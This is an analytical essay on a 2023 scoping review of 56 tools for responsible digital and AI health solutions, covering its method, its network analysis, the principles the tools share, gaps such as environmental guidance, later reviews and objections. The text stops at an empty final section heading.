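# Pascale Lehoux and colleagues' 2023 scoping review of responsibility tools for digital and AI health solutions

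## What the review asked and how it was carried out

*Tools to foster responsibility in digital solutions* (Lehoux, Rivard and colleagues, 2023) is a scoping review that maps 56 checklists, guides and frameworks meant to make digital health solutions more responsible. Governments, companies, charities and academics have issued such documents since the mid-2010s. A digital health solution is an electronic system that uses software, and possibly hardware, to generate, store or process health data. Examples include a program that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to screen patients for diabetic eye disease and a virtual-reality treatment for chronic back pain that uses no AI. These systems can expose personal data, serve some patients worse than others, and add to the energy use and waste of health care. The review appeared in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in February 2023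 and is aimed at policymakers in health and innovation.

Pascale Lehoux, a professor of health management and policy at the Université de Montréal, led In Fieri, a research programme on responsible innovation in health. Of her four co-authors, Lysanne Rivard and Robson Rocha de Oliveira worked at the Center for Public Health Research in Montréal, Carl Mörch at an AI institute of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and Hassane Alami at Oxford. The five had written together before. In *Peut-on innover de façon responsable en temps de pandémie?*, a May 2020 brief for public decision-makers and developers, Lehoux, Alami and colleagues (2020) discussed remote care, a contact-tracing app and an algorithm for rationing intensive care together, and held that a tracing app should ideally run on data centres with clean power. The later review also covers both AI and ordinary software, and counts environmental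 harm as a matter of responsibility.

According to the review's abstract, many frameworks and tools exist, but people still dispute which principles developers and health organisations ought to put into practice. Lehoux and colleagues asked what kinds of practice-oriented tools are available, which principles those tools mainly rely on, and what limitations they have. They define a practice-oriented tool as a framework or set of principles with clear explanations of how to apply it. A guide that tells a project team what to check, and when, would meet that definition, but a charter that only commits its signatories to fairness would not.

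A scoping review is a systematic search that maps what exists on a subject. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, recommend it for researchers who want to know what types of evidence a field contains or where its gaps lie. Finding out whether a treatment works requires a systematic review, in which researchers appraise the studies for bias and synthesise the results. Researchers generally skip that appraisal in a scoping review, and they can include material from outside academic journals. Peters, Marnie and colleagues (2021), in *Scoping reviews*, list mapping existing tools as one use of the format.

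So the method suits the first two questions well, because it can establish which principles appear in a body of tools and how often. It suits the third, about limitations, less well. Reviewers can record from a tool's documentation whether its makers explained how they developed it and which subjects they left out. But they can't establish this way whether the tool is good, and they would have to study people using it to learn whether it changes the software those people build. Munn and colleagues warn that a scoping review may offer very little concrete guidance for policy, because nobody has appraised its sources. Yet Peters and colleagues cite a count in which 262 of 494 scoping reviews were aimed at government authorities and policymakers.

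The review covers other digital health solutions as well as AI because AI depends entirely on digital infrastructure. Lehoux and colleagues give this reason in a second paper, *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* (Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), which they published with two further colleagues in August 2023. They use the inclusive label "DAI solutions" for digital systems with or without AI. The harms they list support the wider scope because they can arise without AI. Badly designed digital services widen health inequalities, and more devices and data centres mean more mining, electricity use and discarded electronics. Including digital tools also brought in guidance that a search for AI ethics could easily miss, such as a trustworthiness checklist for mobile health apps and a design framework for blockchain. However, some principles,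 such as explainability, apply mostly to learning algorithms, so a percentage taken over all 56 tools includes tools whose makers had little reason to mention them.

### Responsible Innovation in Health

The review takes its idea of responsibility from Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH), a framework that the Montréal group published in *Introducing responsible innovation in health* (Silva, Lehoux and colleagues, 2018). The group started from "responsible research and innovation", a school of thought that shaped European research policy in the 2010s. Its premise is that innovators should anticipate the effects of their work and involve the people affected. The group found it too generic for health care, with too little about the firms that finance and sell new technology. RIH therefore covers the product, the process of making it and the organisation behind it, through nine attributes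 in five value domains.

| Value domain | Attribute | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Population health | Health relevance | Does the innovation address an important health problem where its users live? |
| | Ethical, legal and social issues | Did its developers try to reduce these problems? |
| | Health inequalities | Does it promote health equity? |
| Health system | Inclusiveness | Did the relevant people take part in its development? |
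| | Responsiveness | Does it answer a need or challenge of the health system? |
| | Level and intensity of care | Can the health system sustain the level of care it requires? |
| Economic | Frugality | Does it give more value to more people with fewer resources? |
| Organisational | Business model | Does its producer seek to give more value to users, purchasers and society? |
| Environmental | Eco-responsibility | Does it limit environmental harm over its whole life cycle? |

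The last three rows take the framework well beyond the usual lists of AI ethics principles. One example in the 2018 paper, relevant to all three rows, is a social enterprise that makes a menstrual cup. The cup lasts up to ten years, costs 95% less than disposable products in the long run, and avoids their waste. Through a "buy one, give one" scheme, the enterprise gives free cups to young women in developing countries. Under business model, Silva and colleagues worry about venture capital. They read the research as showing that investors' expectations of fast growth and high returns tend to produce devices that health systems cannot afford and that may add little for patients.

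RIH treats responsibility as a matter of degree. An innovation may do well on frugality and poorly on inclusiveness, and its responsibility also depends on the setting. Another example is a hand-powered nebuliser, a device that turns medicine into a mist for inhaling. It performs as well as an electric one, at less than half the projected price, and is most valuable in remote places with little or no electricity. However, the 2018 authors exclude outright any innovation without proof of safety and effectiveness, and any whose producer behaves illegally, unethically or unsustainably. The team later turned these ideas into a scoring instrument for digital solutions.

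The review used RIH first to widen its search. In *Thematic analysis of tools for health innovators and organisation leaders*, a study of a subset of the same tools, Rivard, Lehoux and colleagues (2023) report that the team looked for practical guidance on familiar principles of AI and digital ethics, such as fairness, and also on the RIH domains, whose criteria include frugality, business models and eco-responsibility. Tools did not have to cover every domain, and only 11 of the 34 in that subset gave any guidance on environmental sustainability. The broad search makes the review's negative findings more convincing, because if the team had searched for AI ethics alone, it would have been hard to tell whether a shortage of environmental guidance was real or resulted from narrow search terms.

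### Search and selection

According to the abstract, Lehoux and colleagues searched six academic databases and three databases of grey literature, which is material that organisations issue outside academic publishing. Rivard and colleagues list the academic databases as PubMed, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore (engineering), arXiv (preprints), and two social-science indexes, IBSS and Sociological Abstracts. They list the grey-literature sources as OpenGrey, the Canadian Medical Association's database of clinical practice guidelines, and the catalogue of Government of Canada publications. The team also searched for various combinations of key terms using Google's advanced search and DuckDuckGo.

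Those two search engines probably found a large share of the tools. According to the August 2023 paper, 12 of the 56 tools came from the academic literature and 44 from the grey literature. The grey literature tools include documents from IBM, KPMG, the World Economic Forum and the government of New South Wales, which are unlikely to appear in a Canadian guideline database. Search engines were a sensible choice for such material, but their results change over time, which makes the search harder to repeat exactly.

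To qualify, a tool had to be in English or French and to date from between January 2015 and January 2021, a window that closed two years before the review appeared. The team left out three sorts of material:

- highly technical tools, such as code on the software-sharing site GitHub
- very specific ones, such as a single cybersecurity measure
- very extensive ones, such as a whole ministry programme

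The remaining tools are in the middle of the range: documents that a manager, clinician or developer can read and act on. That is a reasonable scope for a review aimed at policymakers, but it means the findings don't cover tools such as software that tests a model for bias, which some developers might consider the most practical kind.

The team documented the selection in a flow chart that follows the scoping-review extension of PRISMA, a family of reporting standards. The extension dates from 2018 and has 20 essential items and 2 optional ones. It covers what reviewers should report, so following it does not by itself show that a search was good.

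The final set included 19 health-specific tools and 37 generic ones that apply across sectors. One of the health tools, an AI checklist for mental health and suicide prevention called the Canada Protocol, is by Mörch, a co-author of the review. This conflict of interest is less serious than it would be in a review that ranked tools by quality, and Mörch did not do the coding.

### Coding the principles

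According to Lehoux and colleagues' August 2023 paper, Rivard and Rocha de Oliveira categorised each principle in the 56 tools by the definition given in the tool. This is better than going by labels, because two tools might use the same word for different things. For example, one guide might use "transparency" for telling patients who receives their data, while another might use it for showing a physician how an algorithm reached its output. Going by the definitions, a coder can put these in separate categories despite the shared label.

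The coding produced 40 principles. The team also coded characteristics of the tools, such as their intended users and general approach. It then compared groups of tools using counts and percentages.

Some of the 40 categories may overlap, so closely related ideas could count as separate principles. The authors acknowledge that there were too many tools to analyse in depth how the concepts overlap; the number had grown from 3 dated 2016 to 25 dated 2020. When the team later built its own assessment tool, it gave antidiscrimination and fairness as an example of principles it could merge. If the two are counted separately, a tool that mentions only fairness does not add to the count for antidiscrimination, and each principle appears less common than the idea they share.

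### The network analysis

For the last step, the team grouped the tools by whether they came from academia, government or business, and analysed each group as a bipartite network, which has two kinds of node and links only between nodes of different kinds. Here the nodes are tools and principles, and each tool is linked to the principles it relies on.

The team ranked the principles in each subset by degree centrality. In the August 2023 paper Lehoux and colleagues define it as the share of connections a principle has out of all those it could have with the tools in the subset. If k(p) is the number of tools that promote principle p, and N is the number of tools in the subset, then

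C(p) = k(p) / N

This is the standard form for a bipartite network. *HellRank* (2016), a paper on centrality measures, also divides a node's number of links by the number of nodes on the other side. The following example, with four tools and three principles, is invented.

| Invented tool | Transparency | Privacy | Frugality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no |
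| D | no | yes | yes |
| **Degree centrality** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Transparency and privacy tie for first place, and frugality comes next. Ties of this kind can occur in the review's rankings as well.

Dividing by the number of tools avoids artificially low scores. In an ordinary network any node can link to any other, so analysts divide by the total number of nodes minus one, which here would be six. A principle that all four tools promoted would then score only 4/6, or 0.67, even though it had every possible link. *Network characteristics of financial networks* (2023) gives the same reason for dividing only by the number of nodes on the other side. Dividing by the number of tools also lets a reader compare subsets of different sizes, since 3 tools out of 4 and 9 out of 12 both give 0.75. However, a single tool affects scores more in a small subset. One extra tool promoting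 frugality would raise frugality's score by 25 percentage points in the example, and by about 8 in a subset of twelve.

Degree centrality also does not show which principles occur together. If tool C promoted privacy and tool D did not, privacy would still score 0.75, but it would then appear in exactly the same tools as transparency. Readers need to look at the links as well as the ranking to see this overlap.

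Such a ranking also gives every link between a tool and a principle the same weight. A tool that explains a principle briefly counts as much as one that sets out a full procedure for it, and the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI count as much as a checklist for phone apps. Organisations that publish two tools are counted twice, as the European Commission, Accenture Labs and the World Economic Forum are among the 34 tools that Rivard and colleagues list. One of the Forum's entries is a companion guide to a Singaporean framework that is also listed. Some of the agreement in the ranking may therefore come from one document following another.

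## The 56 tools and the principles they promote

Most of the 56 tools describe what a responsible digital solution should be like, and very few give a procedure for building one. Lehoux and colleagues sorted the tools by approach and intended user and reported the results as percentages in their abstract. The counts for approach and user in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| Feature | Category | Tools | Share of the 56 |
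|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generic | 37 | 66.1% |
| | Health-specific | 19 | 33.9% |
| Approach | Normative | 32 | 57.1% |
| | Reflective | 20 | 35.7% |
| | Operational | 2 | 3.6% |
| | Mixed | 2 | 3.6% |
| Intended user | Multiple groups | 30 | 53.6% |
| | Managers | 9 | 16.1% |
| | Developers | 8 | 14.3% |
| | End users | 6 | 10.7% |
| | Policymakers | 3 | 5.4% |

The abstract does not define the four approaches, so these explanations rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. A normative tool sets out what people ought to do, for example that developers should collect only the data a service needs. A reflective tool is a set of questions for the project team to answer, such as who would be harmed if the system made a mistake. An operational tool gives steps to carry out, such as a test to run before launch and what to do if the system fails it. A mixed tool combines approaches.

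Only two of the tools are operational, which is few for a review of practice-oriented tools. This is probably partly because the review excluded code and other highly technical material. Its definition of a practice-oriented tool can also cover a list of well-explained recommendations.

Only three tools are for policymakers alone, although policymakers are the review's audience. Some of the 30 tools for multiple groups may also serve policymakers.

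### Three of the tools

*Canada Protocol* (Mörch, Gupta and Mishara, 2018) sets out 38 questions for anyone who designs or uses AI for mental health care or suicide prevention. They cover the description of the system, privacy and transparency, security, health-related risks, and biases. Many could apply to any AI system, such as who is legally accountable for its decisions and whether people can have their data erased. Others are specific to the field, including what the team plans to do in a suicidal crisis, whether the system can provoke emotions, and how a relationship with the machine might affect a user. No question deals with energy use, electronic waste or affordability.

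The same three researchers explain how they made the checklist in a 2019 paper, also titled *Canada Protocol*. They collected about 450 ethical issues from existing reports and guidelines and cut them to 44. They then ran a two-round Delphi consultation, in which experts comment anonymously and see the group's results between rounds. Sixteen experts took part in the first round and eight in the second. The 16 rated the checklist's relevance at 4.06 out of 5 on average, but 13 of them could not say whether AI developers would use it. Eleven were unsure whether mental health professionals would, and three more thought they would not. Mörch and colleagues concluded that each group of users might need its own version. Their experience suggests that a tool for multiple groups, the most common kind in the review, may not fit any one group's daily work well.

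The mHealth App Trustworthiness checklist is for developers of health apps for phones. In *Development of the mHealth App Trustworthiness checklist* (2019), van Haasteren, Gille and colleagues drew the 41 items from 15 studies of physical activity apps, focus groups with 20 adults recruited at a Swiss university, and expert feedback. The items describe what makes an app seem trustworthy to its users. They include encryption and clear privacy policies, but also attractive design, download numbers and positive reviews, which do not make an app safer.

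A year later, van Haasteren, Vayena and Powell (2020), in *The Mobile Health App Trustworthiness Checklist*, surveyed people who had worked on apps about the items, and 23 completed the survey. The researchers removed an item on whether an app can tell users about errors in its measurements because eleven respondents rated it negatively and ten positively, although the researchers regard such information as vital to users' trust. At respondents' suggestion, they added an item on disclosing the app's business model. The review's set contains the 2019 version, which predates these changes. The changes show how much a tool's principles can depend on whom its makers consult.

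The generic tools tend to be broader. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, is the work of 52 experts whom the European Commission brought together in 2018. An organisation uses it to assess its own AI system against seven requirements:

- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- it works safely and reliably, even under attack
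- it protects privacy and uses data of good quality
- it is transparent about how it works
- it treats people fairly and is accessible to them
- it takes account of society and the environment
- its makers answer for its effects

Organisations can pick the questions relevant to their system and add others for their sector. The experts collected feedback on a first version through an online survey, interviews with European organisations and an online forum, then shortened the list and separated legal obligations from recommendations. They presented the final version on 17 July 2020, as Wahl (2020) reports in *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*. Unlike the Canada Protocol, the list covers the environment. None of its seven requirements is specific to health, so a hospital would probably have to add questions about clinical risk.

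### How many principles the tools share

Lehoux and colleagues report that 93% of the 40 principles, or 37, came from tools published before 2019. Later tools, including the 25 from 2020, therefore added only about three. The makers of these later tools mostly chose principles that were already in use.

The abstract gives three counts of how widely the tools share these principles:

- 19 principles each appear in at least half of the generic tools.
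- 10 principles each appear in at least half of the health-specific tools.
- 21 principles are each missing from at least half of all the tools.

The abstract's statement that "50% or more of the generic tools promote up to 19 principles" is ambiguous, because it could also mean that a typical generic tool contains as many as 19. The August 2023 paper supports the reading in the list above. It gives a minimum number of tools for each count of principles: at least 10 of the 19 health-specific tools, at least 20 of the 37 generic ones, and at least 29 of all 56. Minimums make sense if the team counted how many tools promote each principle, because that number would differ from one principle to the next. If the team had instead counted the principles in each tool, it would have had one exact number of tools to report for each group.

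On this reading, no single tool has to promote all 19 common principles. If at least 20 generic tools promote each of the 19, there are at least 380 links between generic tools and principles, an average of just over ten per tool. The same calculation for the health-specific tools gives at least 100 links, or about five per tool. The true averages are higher because these figures leave out the less common principles.

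Lehoux and colleagues interpret the difference between 10 and 19 as a sign that health-specific tools rely on a small number of principles. That may be right, but the counts depend on how much the tools overlap as well as how many principles each one covers. A checklist for suicide prevention and a framework for epidemic apps could each cover many principles and have few in common. The cut-off also matters in a group of only 19 tools, because a principle that appears in nine of them would be counted if it appeared in one more.

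Still, the result is a little surprising, because one might expect tools for a single sector with a long tradition of professional ethics to agree on more principles than tools for every sector. Perhaps the makers of health tools leave out matters that medical law and research ethics boards already cover.

### The range from 0% to 83.8%

The abstract also reports that the frequency of the principles ranges from 0% for environmental sustainability to 83.8% for transparency. Neither figure can be a share of all 56 tools.

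The team found the 40 principles in the tools, so every principle must appear in at least one tool. Rivard and colleagues later found that 11 of the 56 tools (about 20%) include guidance on environmental sustainability, and all 11 are generic.

The figure for transparency, 83.8%, does not fit the full set either, since 47 of the 56 tools would be 83.9% and 46 would be 82.1%. Among the 19 health-specific tools, the closest possible share is 84.2%, or 16 tools. The figure does fit the 37 generic tools, because 31 of 37 rounds to 83.8%. No other group size from 1 to 56 can produce that percentage.

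The range most likely combines results from two groups. Transparency appears in 31 of the 37 generic tools, and environmental sustainability appears in none of the 19 health-specific ones. This explanation is inferred from the published figures and is not stated in the review. The transparency figure almost certainly comes from the generic tools. The source of the environmental figure is less certain, because any group without an environmental tool would give 0%, and Rivard and colleagues' subset includes only seven of the 19 health-specific tools. However, the abstract compares generic with health-specific tools immediately afterwards, so that comparison is the obvious candidate.

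If the reconstruction is right, it also limits what the figures for the whole set can be.

| Principle | Generic tools (37) | Health-specific tools (19) | All tools (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 (84%) | 15 at most (79%) | 31 to 46 (55% to 82%) |
| Environmental sustainability | 11 to 21 (30% to 57%) | 0 | 11 to 21 (20% to 38%) |

The upper limit for transparency is based on the assumption that 83.8% is the highest share in either group, which means that at most 15 health-specific tools promote it. The upper limit for environmental sustainability includes all ten generic tools outside Rivard and colleagues' subset, because any of them might mention it.

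Taken at face value, 0% would mean that a health ministry looking for environmental guidance had nothing to start from. If the reconstruction is right, the ministry could adapt guidance from the generic tools. The high figure for transparency also needs care because the term is broad. In the European assessment list, it includes tracing how a system reached a result, explaining that result, and communicating with users, so developers may have to do quite different things to follow two tools that both promote transparency.

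### Academic and business tools

According to the abstract, the principles in academic tools form a scattered network, while the business sector emphasises closely connected ones. Principles are closely connected when they tend to appear in the same tools, as transparency, accountability and data protection would be if most companies' guides covered all three. In a scattered network, each tool promotes principles that few other tools share.

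The business tools in Rivard and colleagues' subset suggest that companies might share a focus on things they can manage internally and that help them keep their customers' trust. Accenture Labs, the research arm of a consultancy, recommends a code of data ethics and a committee that staff can consult about dilemmas. Avanade, a technology firm, argues in its guide that good digital ethics creates value for shareholders and others because people prefer to work for, invest in and buy from companies that behave ethically. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, calls transparency and explainability an "imperative" in the title of its document.

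Companies' tools may be closely connected because they reflect real agreement about what matters, or equally because they all leave out the same difficult subjects. Research on a wider set of AI ethics documents gives some support to the second explanation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a study that compared documents from companies, public bodies and non-governmental organisations. The companies' documents covered a narrower range of ethical issues and concentrated on client-facing issues and technical fixes. Companies also involved fewer outside participants in writing them and engaged less with law and regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review of AI ethics guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) note a related suspicion that companies use such documents to turn social problems into technical ones, or to avoid regulation altogether.

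But companies do not all leave out the same things. In Rivard and colleagues' subset, the tools from Avanade and the consultancy Deloitte include environmental guidance, while those from IBM, KPMG and Accenture Labs do not. The three tools in the subset that appeared in journals or conference proceedings do not include it either, so the academic tools were no broader than the business ones on the environment.

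The number of principles in each tool could also affect how connected the principles look. Two tools that each contained 15 of the 40 principles, chosen at random, would share about 5.6 on average (15 × 15 / 40), which is more than a third of each list. Two tools with five random principles each would share only about 0.6, or an eighth of each list. If the business guides cover more principles per tool than the academic ones, their principles will look more closely connected even without real agreement between companies. The abstract does not give the number of principles per tool in each sector, so how much of the contrast comes from this effect is unclear.

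Researchers often write tools for narrow problems, so academic tools may promote different principles even if academics agree on values. Of the three tools from journals and conference proceedings, one deals with the trustworthiness of health apps, one with the epidemiological and legal assessment of COVID-19 apps, and one with AI and social equality. Public health law is relevant to a framework for epidemic apps, but a general guide to app design might leave it out.

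## The gaps the review identified and its advice to policymakers

The makers of most of the 56 tools do not explain how they developed them. Lehoux and colleagues report that only 10 of the tools (17.9%) rely on a formal methodology, and that none of the makers reported how they had assessed their tool's quality.

The reviewers do not seem to have required much for a methodology to count as formal, because the August 2023 paper describes the methods in these tools as ways of engaging people, such as workshops and consultations. The finding also reflects only what the tools' makers wrote down, and they may have done more. For example, Mörch and colleagues described their consultation on the Canada Protocol in a separate paper, so a coder who read only the checklist would have missed it.

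Lehoux and colleagues argue that this lack of rigour defeats the purpose of the tools, because clinical leaders are unlikely to adopt a tool if they think its quality or credibility is low. That is plausible, but the August 2023 paper supports it with a quotation from the review and gives no figures on uptake. The Canada Protocol experts' doubts about its uptake suggest that a careful method may not be enough to persuade people to use a tool.

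Even if all 56 tools were based on a formal methodology, a health ministry would still not know which of them make software more responsible. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), Berman, Goyal and Madaio analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluators had tested usability, usually with small groups in a laboratory setting. Few had tested effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool changes AI development in the way its makers want. For example, a template for documenting datasets may be easy for engineers to fill in without making the companies that adopt it misuse data less often.

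### Mixing and matching

The tools also differ widely. Lehoux and colleagues worry that this variety makes it easier for people to "mix and match" principles without a solid conceptual framework. They take the phrase from a 2019 article by the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the risks of putting digital ethics into practice.

Suppose a company sells data from its sleep-tracking app. It could adopt a guide that focuses on explainability, borrow a question about fairness from a second guide, and ignore every guide that covers selling data. It could then keep selling the data while publishing only true statements about its ethics.

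As evidence, Lehoux and colleagues note that the health-specific tools share few principles and that most tools leave many out. These counts show that the opportunity exists, but researchers would have to study how companies choose their tools to find out whether they take it.

Combining tools can also be sensible. A hospital that wants to assess a suicide-prevention chatbot might use the Canada Protocol and add questions about energy from the European assessment list. The hospital needs a reason for its selection that does not depend on the answers it expects, and a conceptual framework can supply one. Under Responsible Innovation in Health, an assessor who skips eco-responsibility leaves one of nine attributes blank, which anyone reading the assessment can see. However, organisations can also choose a framework for the answers they expect, so using one reduces the problem without removing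 it.

### Environmental guidance and organisation leaders

According to the abstract, several tools ignore important social, economic and environmental issues. Rivard and colleagues followed up on the environmental gap by studying 34 of the tools, 27 generic and 7 health-specific. They chose tools with guidance for innovators and senior executives on what to consider or do when developing a digital solution. They searched these for guidance on environmental sustainability, and for advice to an organisation's leaders on what a responsible solution involves and how to achieve one.

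| Guidance in the tool | Tools (of 34) |
|---|---|
| On environmental sustainability | 11 |
| For organisation leaders, on any responsibility issue | 33 |
| On both subjects | 10 |
| For leaders, on supporting environmentally sustainable development | 4 |

None of the 11 environmental tools is among the seven health-specific ones. This could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. If the 11 were distributed at random among the 34 tools, the probability that none would be health-specific is about 5%.

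The 11 tools mostly advise developers to assess a system's environmental impact over its life cycle and then reduce it. A guide from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, mentions the energy used to store and process large volumes of data. The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends data centres and machine learning models that use less power. Syntec Numérique, a French industry association, gives the most specific advice. It tells companies to measure, at least every two years, energy, greenhouse gas emissions, water, paper, electronic waste and the depletion of resources such as minerals, using indicators that an auditor can check.

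Rivard and colleagues found that energy efficiency and waste reduction were the only themes many of the tools shared. Several tools propose life-cycle analysis, but none covers the hardware's whole life cycle, from rare-earth mining to disposal. None deals with how the environmental effects of digital systems harm people's health today, which is probably what a health ministry would care about most.

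The guidance for leaders mainly covers managing data ethics, AI ethics and the risks of data. It includes appointing a chief digital ethics officer, training staff, and making a named person answerable for each AI project. Four tools connect leadership with the environment. One is the framework from Machine Intelligence Garage, a British programme for start-ups, which says leaders should consider environmental impact when they choose suppliers. Syntec Numérique wants a manager to draw up an action plan and to follow recognised standards in any contract that affects the footprint of the company's IT.

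This connection matters because developers control only part of a system's footprint. They can write efficient software, but someone else often decides which data centre runs it and how soon the organisation replaces its devices. Rivard and colleagues warn that without strong leadership, innovators' efforts may end in "greenwashing".

The study covers only two of the 40 principles, and Rivard and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed links with the others. For example, following a tool's advice to collect less data to protect privacy may also save energy, even if the tool's makers never mention the environment. The gap had also begun to narrow by the time they wrote. They name as a notable exception a guide from the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal, a teaching hospital, which came out after they had collected their data.

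### The recommendation

At the end of the abstract, Lehoux and colleagues tell policymakers that they have a solid body of knowledge on which to base their role, although consensus is lacking. They conclude that the tools' weaknesses call for "an integrated and methodologically sound approach" to responsibility in digital health solutions.

The tools have little rigour, but they could still provide a solid basis for policy, probably through their set of principles, which had nearly stopped growing by 2019. The weakness is probably in how makers have turned those principles into tools. If so, a ministry would gain little by commissioning another list of principles and would do better to fund work on how developers and hospitals can apply the existing ones. "Integrated" presumably means that one approach should cover health, social, economic and environmental issues together, since the August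 2023 paper criticises most tools for failing to do so.

The advice is so general that a minister could accept all of it without changing any policy. The abstract does not specify whether governments should legislate, set conditions on public purchasing, certify products or fund research. It does not rank the 40 principles or offer a way to settle conflicts between them, such as when a larger training dataset would make an algorithm fairer but use more energy. Rivard and colleagues are hardly more specific, urging policymakers and regulators to address the gaps swiftly. The team's next step was to build an assessment tool aimed mainly at clinicians.

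### Later reviews

Two later reviews also found little attention to the environment, although neither is a repeat of the 2023 review. *Strategic Governance Tools for AI in Digital Health* (Quttainah, 2026) reviews 46 documents about AI in health from 2015 to 2025. Eight (17.4%) cover environmental sustainability and five (10.9%) cover frugality, while 35 (76.1%) cover transparency. The review sorts the documents into the same four approaches as the 2023 review and classes 12 (26.1%) as operational, compared with 2 of the 56 tools in the 2023 review.

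These figures, which would suggest that tools have become more practical, are hard to rely on. Quttainah's appendix lists the 46 documents, but many are not tools for governing AI. They include studies of hospital waste treatment, energy use in Egyptian homes, and remote consultations for melanoma patients. At least one report appears twice. Roughly two thirds of the entries deal with energy, waste, carbon or similar subjects, which does not fit the finding that only eight documents cover environmental sustainability, so readers cannot check the percentages against the list.

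The other review, *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. It examined how 673 papers on AI in hospitals, published up to December 2023, treated six principles from the World Health Organization (WHO), and it distinguished brief mentions from in-depth discussion. Of these papers, 49% discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth and 45% discussed transparency in depth. Only 6% did so for responsiveness and sustainability, which the WHO treats as a single principle.

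| Review | Material | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivard and colleagues | Tools for digital solutions in any sector | January 2015 to January 2021 | Guidance on environmental sustainability | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Quttainah | Documents on AI in health | 2015 to 2025 | Presence of environmental sustainability | 8 of 46 (17%) |
| Ihaddouchen and colleagues | Research papers on AI in hospitals | Up to December 2023 | In-depth discussion of responsiveness and sustainability | 39 of 673 (6%) |

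The last column is not good evidence of a decline. A paper on bias in an intensive-care algorithm has less reason to discuss electricity than a general guide to responsible AI does, and in-depth discussion is a stricter test than presence. The periods also overlap, so Quttainah's figure mixes recent documents with ones from the years that the 2023 review covers. The direction of the apparent trend depends on the starting point. Quttainah's 17% is lower than the 32% for Rivard and colleagues' whole subset, but higher than the figure for their seven health-specific tools, none of which covers the environment.

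Comparisons within the larger review are safer because the same researchers coded all its papers the same way. None of the 44 papers that develop a specific clinical AI application discusses sustainability in depth. Ihaddouchen and colleagues suggest that researchers see it as less urgent than accuracy and patient safety, and that funders and regulators rarely require an environmental assessment. Ihaddouchen's team wants policymakers to consider standard measures of energy use and environmental footprint, a more concrete proposal than any in the 2023 abstract.

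### Newer guidelines

Newer guidelines have done more to fill the gap in rigour than the gap in scope. *FUTURE-AI*, a guideline that Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) published in the *BMJ*, covers health care AI from design to monitoring after deployment. According to their 2023 preprint, a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries reviewed the literature, grouped the requirements they found under six principles, and drafted recommendations. The experts then revised the draft through seven rounds of feedback, in which the organisers analysed both votes and comments. The process took two years and produced 30 recommended practices. The method is clearly formal, but agreement among experts does not show that the practices work.

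The six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. None covers the environment, affordability or the developer's business model, so any advice on those subjects has to come from the 30 individual practices. The guideline also applies only to AI, not to the ordinary software that the 2023 review covers.

A second example is TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for reporting medical research on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to Ihaddouchen and colleagues, its recommendations include reporting how much computing a model needs, but it has no concrete measure of energy use or environmental impact.

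### Objections

The review's search ended in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to a wide public. Lehoux and colleagues partly address this gap when they discuss how quickly tools were multiplying. Because 93% of the principles came from tools published before 2019, they are confident that they missed no significant ones. About generative AI itself, they say only that people will need to keep up with new technology and apply the team's assessment tool rigorously.

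The 93% figure does not rule out new principles raised by later technology. Still, the best-known problems of generative AI seem to fit the old categories. Ihaddouchen and colleagues mention false but clinically plausible statements, a safety problem, and vast, poorly documented training data, a transparency problem. They found that 60 papers on generative AI discussed much the same principles as the other papers, with only one covering sustainability in depth. However, they were looking for the WHO's six principles, so they could not have found a seventh. The procedures are probably more outdated than the principles. A team can test a program that detects eye disease by comparing its answers with a specialist's diagnosis, but a chatbot can give a patient an unlimited range of answers.

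Another objection is that counting principles favours long lists. A guide that gives 20 principles a sentence each looks more complete than one that explains thoroughly how to protect patients' data, but the second may be far more useful. A cybersecurity checklist is no worse for leaving out frugality. This is a good reason not to rank tools by the number of principles they contain, and the published accounts of the review do not rank them that way. The objection is weaker against the environmental finding, which concerns a whole group of tools, because a hospital can make up for a narrow tool by adding another only if some tool covers the missing subject.

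Other researchers doubt that better tools are the remedy. In *Tooling with ethics in technology*, Goñi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) examined 127 technology ethics tools from a partly EU-funded online repository. Of these, 69 prepare or train people outside any particular project, 54 support them during one, and only three are for use after a product's release. The makers of 77 tools do not define the ethical framework they rely on. Most of the tools are guides, many of them PDF files, and Goñi and colleagues doubt that reading a document or completing a checklist does much to change how people think. Their examples of checklists include the Montréal group's own tool for Responsible Innovation in Health. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, a critique that draws on earlier reviews, similarly argues that most toolkits embody a reductionist view of ethics, which limits how much change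 they can bring about.

Goñi and colleagues still see a use for tools, but they find more promise in card games and simulations that make people work through a decision. They also want developers to keep learning from a product once people are using it. A better-researched checklist, which is roughly what the 2023 review calls for, would not meet these criticisms by itself.

Some indirect evidence supports the sceptics. The WHO published its guidance on AI in health in 2021, and Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that papers discussed an average of two of its principles in depth both before and after it came out. Research papers are only a rough guide to what hospitals do, though. Berman and colleagues also cite research in which companies' cultures and incentives kept staff from acting on ethical principles, and in which firms used impact assessments to their own advantage. Checklists cannot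 change those incentives, but governments can change some of them, for example by requiring an independent assessment before a public hospital buys a system. To find out whether the tools help, Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where the US Department of Education runs a clearinghouse that appraises studies of whether teaching methods work.

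## The assessment tool the authors built from the review

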